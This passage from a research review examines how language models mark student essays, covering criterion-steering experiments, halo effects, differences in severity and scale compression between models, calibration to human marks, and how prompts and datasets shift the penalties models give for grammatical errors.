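But the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.0074 points, about 1.7% of the average size of its effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0036 to 0.0117, so the advantage is probably real but far too small to matter. Four criteria raised the mark and had reliable directions: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, and spelling and punctuation. None of the ten possible comparisons among them showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction.

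The spelling and punctuation direction had the largest effect on marks. It even raised the marks of essays with damaged vocabulary more than the vocabulary direction did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' marks may depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that the probes found, though they say the result does not prove this.

Noise in the directions could have hidden a larger advantage. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction added 0.670 points and the mismatched one added 0.605. This gap of 0.065 is almost nine times the overall gap and exceeds the 0.05 points that the researchers had set as the minimum for a meaningful advantage. Even in these cases, the mismatched direction had 90% of the matching direction's effect.

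### Separate judgements can add up to one mark

The models could separate grammar from vocabulary and still produce these near-equal effects. For example, a hypothetical scorer might score the two separately and average them. An essay with 3 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary would get 4. Raising either score by one point would bring the mark to 4.5, so the matching direction would have no advantage.

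An advantage would appear if the score for the undamaged criterion had no room to rise. If the maximum were 6, an essay that already had 6 for vocabulary could gain only through grammar. The result is therefore evidence against a scorer with such limits, but a model's activations need not have a maximum.

The researchers' further checks don't settle the question. When they removed the part that all the criteria's directions shared, the remainder no longer raised the mark, which suggests that most of the effect came from that shared part. But when they removed only the overlap between two criteria at a time, the matching remainders still raised the mark by 0.19 points more than a random push, and the mismatched ones by 0.18 points more. The researchers think these remainders probably still contained some of the shared part.

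A more direct test would be to ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary marks. If the grammar direction raised the grammar mark without changing the vocabulary mark, the model would have some separate control over grammar, regardless of the overall mark.

A lower overall mark after grammar damage need not mean that the model judged grammar as a separate criterion. *Beyond Agreement* found that language models respond to many rubric criteria, but all of those responses could come from a single general impression of the essay. This could also help explain why Jadhav and colleagues still found a penalty after telling models to ignore grammar. If errors lower the mark by making the whole essay seem worse, the model has no separate grammar deduction to leave out. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models in that study.

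Asking for a mark on each criterion doesn't guarantee separate judgements. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes how LLM judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when the text is clearly weaker on one of them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on one criterion can also change for the same text, depending on which other criteria it judges at the same time.

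Some models do seem to keep the marks separate, as three of the four GPT models did in the newsletter's test on a single essay.

### Merged criteria or copied halo?

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The models may merge criteria that the test keeps separate, or they may reproduce the halo effect in human marking, where an overall impression influences the separate marks. The researchers cannot tell which is right because the 75 BESTEP answers have only overall human marks.

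In another set of essays, human marks for different criteria agreed closely. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, that 80 trained markers had each scored overall and on ten separate aspects. The analysis kept only the 12 most consistent markers and adjusted the average marks for severity. The rank correlation with the overall mark, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.993 for complexity of language, 0.982 for logic and 0.976 for willingness to communicate.

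The halo effect may explain part of this, especially since the markers gave the overall mark first. But good writers also tend to do well on most criteria, so the marks would correlate even without it. Either way, a model trained on marks like these would have little basis for distinguishing one criterion from another.

The close correlations also make it hard to verify a model's mark on one criterion, because a model could seem to judge that criterion well just by judging the whole essay. GPT-4.1's overall mark correlated at 0.927 with the human marks for complexity, while its complexity mark correlated at only 0.848. Llama 3.1's complexity mark did better than its overall mark, at 0.814 against 0.758.

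Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter test, which measures whether a scorer can find a student's weak spots. They put all ten marks on a common scale and looked for aspects on which a student did unusually badly relative to their own average. For accuracy, the aspect closest to grammar, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 both scored 24.7 out of 100 and Qwen 2.5 scored 16.8. Flagging every essay would score about 12. A single human marker scored only 26.1, so people also found it hard to separate accuracy from the rest of an essay.

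That result makes the halo reading more plausible, but it doesn't explain where the models in *Inside the Scorer* would have learned the halo. The researchers did not train them on any BESTEP marks, so they would have had to learn it from their general training text, perhaps from marked essays or teachers' comments.

Huang and colleagues suggest collecting human marks on each criterion and measuring how strongly the marks correlate. Having people mark the damaged essays without seeing the originals would be even more informative. If vocabulary marks fell when only the grammar had changed, the cause would be halo (or a side effect of the damage) rather than a difference in the students' skill. Comparing the models' marks in the same way would extend Sunkavalli's work on halo in LLM marks.

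### How far this applies to working scorers

The study's results may not apply to the scorers that schools and exam boards would use. None of its models was trained to follow instructions, and the largest, with about 10 billion parameters, was far smaller than the two that Jadhav and colleagues tested. Chi and colleagues did not try steering, but they could predict human marks from the activations of a model trained for chat, so that part of the result probably applies more widely.

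The 25 models' marks correlated only moderately with the human marks, with a median of 0.41 and none reaching 0.8. A model might fail to separate the criteria simply because it is a poor scorer. But among the seven models with correlations of at least 0.6, the matching direction's advantage was still only 0.011 points, or 1.9% of its effect. Better scorers therefore showed no sign of separating the criteria more, although these seven models' correlations span a narrow range and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the correlations.

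All the directions come from just 26 strong answers to one test, with 5 to 12 pairs of essays for each direction and the same grading prompt throughout. The study also does not report how much each kind of damage lowered the models' marks, so we can't compare these penalties with those in the earlier tests.

### Duolingo's separate slots

Developers can build the criteria into the scorer instead of relying on a model to separate them internally. According to a 2026 report by Madnani and colleagues, which *Inside the Scorer* summarises, the designers of the Duolingo English Test do this by dividing writing ability into components and letting any measure from a language model affect the mark only through its own component. They argue that scoring directly with deep learning gives up both control and the ability to check the result.

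Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) lists four components for writing, with an example of how the program measures each:

| Component | Example measure |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer |
| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | Average depth of the diagrams that show how each sentence's words depend on one another |

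In a simplified version with invented marks and equal weights, an essay gets 5 for content and 4 for each of the other three components, so its overall mark is 4.25. If damage to the grammar lowers the grammar component to 2 and changes nothing else, the overall mark falls to 3.75. The tester can see that the whole half-point drop came from grammar, which would not be visible if a single model gave only an overall mark.

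The slots limit how far a measure can move the mark, but not what affects the measure. The language model that rates coherence might give a lower rating to an essay with broken grammar, either because the errors obscure the links between ideas or because the experts' ratings contained halo. If coherence in the example fell from 4 to 3, the essay would lose another quarter of a point because of its grammar, but the loss would appear under coherence.

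A grammar measure can also miss grammatical errors. The depth of a sentence's diagram shows how complex the grammar is, not whether it is correct. "My sister plan to study abroad" has the same structure as the correct sentence, so both should get the same value. Duolingo's grammar component also covers the frequency and severity of errors, which need other measures. Spelling counts under vocabulary, so a tester who misspelled words and looked only at the grammar component could wrongly conclude that the scorer ignored the misspellings.

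Duolingo reports that its automated writing marks correlate at 0.85 with human marks, close to the 0.87 between two humans. In its manual, Duolingo takes this as a sign that the program gives the same components the same weights as human markers do. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the components tend to rise and fall together and quite different weights could produce nearly the same ranking. Damaging one component at a time would test the claim directly by showing which component scores change and how much each change lowers the final mark.

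## Do models that agree on ranking also agree on marks?

Two scorers can put essays in the same order and still give them very different marks. Several studies from 2026 measured how far language models differ in this way. They used unchanged essays, with no inserted errors, so they do not measure a penalty. They do show how each model uses the mark scale, and differences in that use limit what we can learn by comparing two models' penalties in points.

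### Similar rankings, very different severity

In an audit from August 2026, Sunkavalli had twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba mark 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP. Each model marked its essays three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the marks.

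An ENEM essay gets up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Correlation with human marks | QWK | Average difference from human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.38 | +30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | 0.33 | −23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.25 | −189 |

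All twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models were similar by that measure. Yet Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays marks that were 219 points apart, or 22% of the scale. QWK did not reliably show such differences either. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same QWK, although their average marks differed by 91 points.

On ASAP, the harshest and most lenient of eleven models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the question, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with one pair of people exaggerates the contrast. The standard deviation of severity is a fairer measure, and it was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models. Severity also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient in Portuguese, but its marks on the English essays averaged 19% of the scale below human marks.

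A perturbation test cancels out most of these differences in severity, except at the bottom of the scale. On ASAP's question 1, marked from 1 to 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.1 marks below the human markers. At that severity, an essay that people had given a 3 would already get the lowest mark, so added errors couldn't reduce it.

### New versions of the same model

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average ENEM mark shifted in all five. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, or 13% of the scale. Going from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest shift was a fall of 19 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Marks did not move steadily in one direction within a family, since the average rose by 45 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 before falling with Sonnet 4.6.

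If a tester marked the original essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the damaged copies later with Sonnet 4.6, the test would show an average penalty of about 133 points even if the errors had no effect on either version's marks. That is as large a share of the scale as some of the penalties for misspelling in *Beyond Agreement*. With the two Nova models, the same mistake would make the damage seem to raise the marks.

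Marking both copies with the same version avoids the problem, but that version can become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. For longer projects, Sunkavalli suggests having the old and new versions mark the same set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift took about 100.

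### Halo and marks for language

One of the five ENEM criteria is command of formal written Portuguese. Sunkavalli reports totals and averages across the criteria but no separate result for this one, so the audit does not show whether the models marked grammar especially harshly.

Sunkavalli's study examines halo, measured as the correlation between a marker's scores on different criteria after a statistical model adjusts for essay quality and the marker's severity. In the pre-registered comparison, this averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for human markers, but the models had marked Portuguese essays and the humans English ones. Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same ASAP essays as the humans, on the same criteria, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models show more halo than humans.

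The closest evidence on a grammar criterion comes from Kucia and colleagues' study of English essays, in which models marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. The study also calculated how many human-marked essays are needed to detect such a bias. Very small samples were often enough for the language criteria, while criteria such as content and organisation typically needed much larger ones. This means the harshness about language was unusually consistent.

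### Marks that crowd the middle

Models can also use less of the scale than people do, which is called compression. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 open-weight models on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of argumentative essays by American students, marked from 1 to 6. The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human markers. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people had marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had marked 1.

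Part of that last pattern would appear even without compression, since essays with an extreme mark from one marker tend to get a less extreme one from another. Sunkavalli checked for this on ASAP by sorting the essays by one human marker's marks and comparing the models' marks with another's. Compression remained on two of the four questions, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth, which had long stories about laughter. Rangel and Davalos also found evidence of compression without sorting the essays, as the standard deviation of the median model's marks was only 0.62 times that of the human marks.

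The same models' marks also tracked length less closely than human marks did. The rank correlation between length and mark was 0.73 for people and 0.42 for the median model, which gave the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 marks too many and the longest fifth 0.78 too few. Shortening an essay may therefore change a prompted model's mark less than it changes the mark from a scorer like EASE, although a correlation across different essays can't establish this.

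The models' agreement with human marks was modest. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had a QWK of 0.604 and the median model 0.481, compared with 0.745 between two people. The models agreed with each other only slightly more than with people, with a median QWK of 0.529 between pairs. On a subset of 50 essays, two newer proprietary models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.748 and 0.734, about the same as two people. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85, because the subset is so small.

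Compression also occurs when proprietary models mark university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The standard deviation of the models' marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average.

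### How compression changes a penalty

If people would take 10 points off an assignment for grammatical errors, a model that responded to those errors as it does to ordinary differences between assignments would take off only 2.5 to 3. It would also take off too few points for a weak argument, so a tester could be wrong to conclude from the small deduction that the model gives little weight to grammar in particular.

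But a model need not respond to damage in this way. The figure of 2.5 to 3 points comes from the slope of a line fitted to the two sets of marks, which depends on two things:

slope = correlation × (spread of the model's marks / spread of the human marks)

A model with a correlation of 0.5 and half the human spread has a slope of 0.25. If the correlation is low because the model gives grammar more weight than people do, its penalty for grammar could be much larger than the slope implies. The slope therefore can't convert a model's penalty into human points.

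Compression also affects comparisons between models. Here are two invented models that mark on a scale from 1 to 6 and take the same half point off for the same errors:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks given to the undamaged essays | 1 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Range used | 4 points | 2 points |
| Penalty | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Penalty as a share of the scale | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty as a share of the range used | 12.5% | 25% |

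Model B's penalty is twice as large relative to the range of marks it uses. If each model's marks are spread evenly over its range, the damaged essay falls behind an eighth of the other essays with Model A and a quarter with Model B. The better measure depends on how the exam uses the marks. If there is a fixed pass mark, losing half a point matters equally with either model. If the best essays win university places, the penalty's share of the range matters more.

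A penalty is better measured against the standard deviation of the model's marks for the undamaged essays than against their range, which depends on only the highest and lowest marks. By that measure, a penalty of 0.5 from the median model in Rangel and Davalos's study is equivalent to about 0.8 from a human marker. Llama's penalty for grammar errors in argumentative essays was twice Qwen's in points, but the two would be equal by this measure if Llama's standard deviation were also twice Qwen's.

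### Adjusting the marks to a human scale

Calibration means using a small set of human-marked essays to adjust a model's marks. The simplest method is to measure the model's average difference from the human marks and subtract it. On the ENEM essays, this reduced Sunkavalli's measure of typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the benefit came from the first few dozen essays, and the remaining error was largely disagreement about individual essays.

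This remaining error affects which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human mark but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but Nova Lite now passed another 16% that had failed on the human mark.

Stretching a model's marks to match the spread of human marks changes the size of a penalty in points, whereas subtracting a constant does not. At Cambridge, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had to stretch the models' combined marks by a factor of 2.11, which would turn a 2-point penalty into 4.2 points. Stretching also magnifies the models' errors. Subtracting a constant from Claude's marks reduced the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Matching the spread as well increased it to 7.6, even though QWK improved.

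Rangel and Davalos tried a more flexible method. They calculated a continuous score for each essay, then used the human-marked essays to find the cut-points at which the score should earn a 2, a 3 and so on. With 100 human-marked essays, the results on the other essays were:

| Method | QWK |
|---|---|
| Best single model, uncalibrated | 0.575 |
| Best single model with cut-points | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models with cut-points | 0.621 |
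| Essay length alone with cut-points | 0.688 |
| Three best models and length with cut-points | 0.758 |

The last method matched the level of agreement between two human markers, but length alone also beat every open-weight model. This result reflects how closely human marks follow length more than it reflects the quality of the essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result has serious consequences.

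Including length would also affect a penalty. In one of their fitted formulas, m is the average mark from the three models:

score = −6.91 + 0.57 × m + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

An essay of 610 words to which all three models gave a 3 scored 3.68, above the cut-point of 3.43 for a mark of 4, so it got a 4. If added errors led one model to lower its mark to 2, the score would fall by 0.19 to 3.49 and the essay would keep its 4. If all three models did so, the score would be 3.11 and the essay would get a 3. It would also get a 3 if it lost a fifth of its words and the models' marks stayed the same. The calibrated scorer could thus fail to show one model's reaction to errors, and could penalise a shorter text that no model had marked down.

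### The prompt and the university

Prompt wording affects how closely a model matches human marks, and it affects some models more than others. Across the 27 prompts that Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues tried, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points out of 100, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT's from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the full rubric instead of no rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Adding a warning about compression and an instruction to use the full scale did not improve any of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

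In their earlier study of the same 153 assignments, Corsi and colleagues found that the worst combination of model and prompt at each university had a larger error than giving every assignment the average mark.

The same prompt change can also make a model more lenient on one set of essays and harsher on another. When Kucia and colleagues replaced a short prompt with the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B's marks on ASAP 2.0 rose from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below. On ELLIPSE, they fell from 0.66 below to 0.83 below. If two studies report different penalties for the same model, different prompts may be the reason.

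The best QWK that Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues achieved by any method also varied by university. It was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, although each model used the same prompt design at all three. Differences in the mix of strong and weak assignments explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest of the gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

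The three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people. Across all the universities, they erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. So if several models deduct similar amounts for bad grammar, that is weak evidence that the amount is right.

### Minor errors in good essays

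Mathew and colleagues concluded that language models penalise minor errors in well-developed essays more than people do. They compared marks from three GPT and three Llama models with human marks on two ASAP questions and on DREsS, a collection of essays by university students learning English. They also counted errors with a grammar checker and read the essays where model and human marks differed most. The checker found at least one error in every essay with the highest human mark. The models often pointed out such errors in their feedback and gave these essays lower marks than people did.

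This evidence is correlational, and compression could produce the same result. Models that rarely give top marks will mark the best essays lower than people do, whether or not those essays contain errors. Mathew and colleagues found such compression in their own data. Every top essay contained a detected error, so they had no flawless top essays for comparison. The best essays also tend to be long, and the models in Rangel and Davalos's study gave long essays too little credit. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets cannot test their idea that people are more tolerant of minor errors.

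In the comments on ASAP's question 7, the story about patience, criticism of conventions, style and organisation best predicted GPT-3.5's marks. For GPT-4.1, praise for ideas was by far the best predictor. If these comments reflect what determined the marks, GPT-3.5 would probably deduct more than GPT-4.1 for the same broken grammar.
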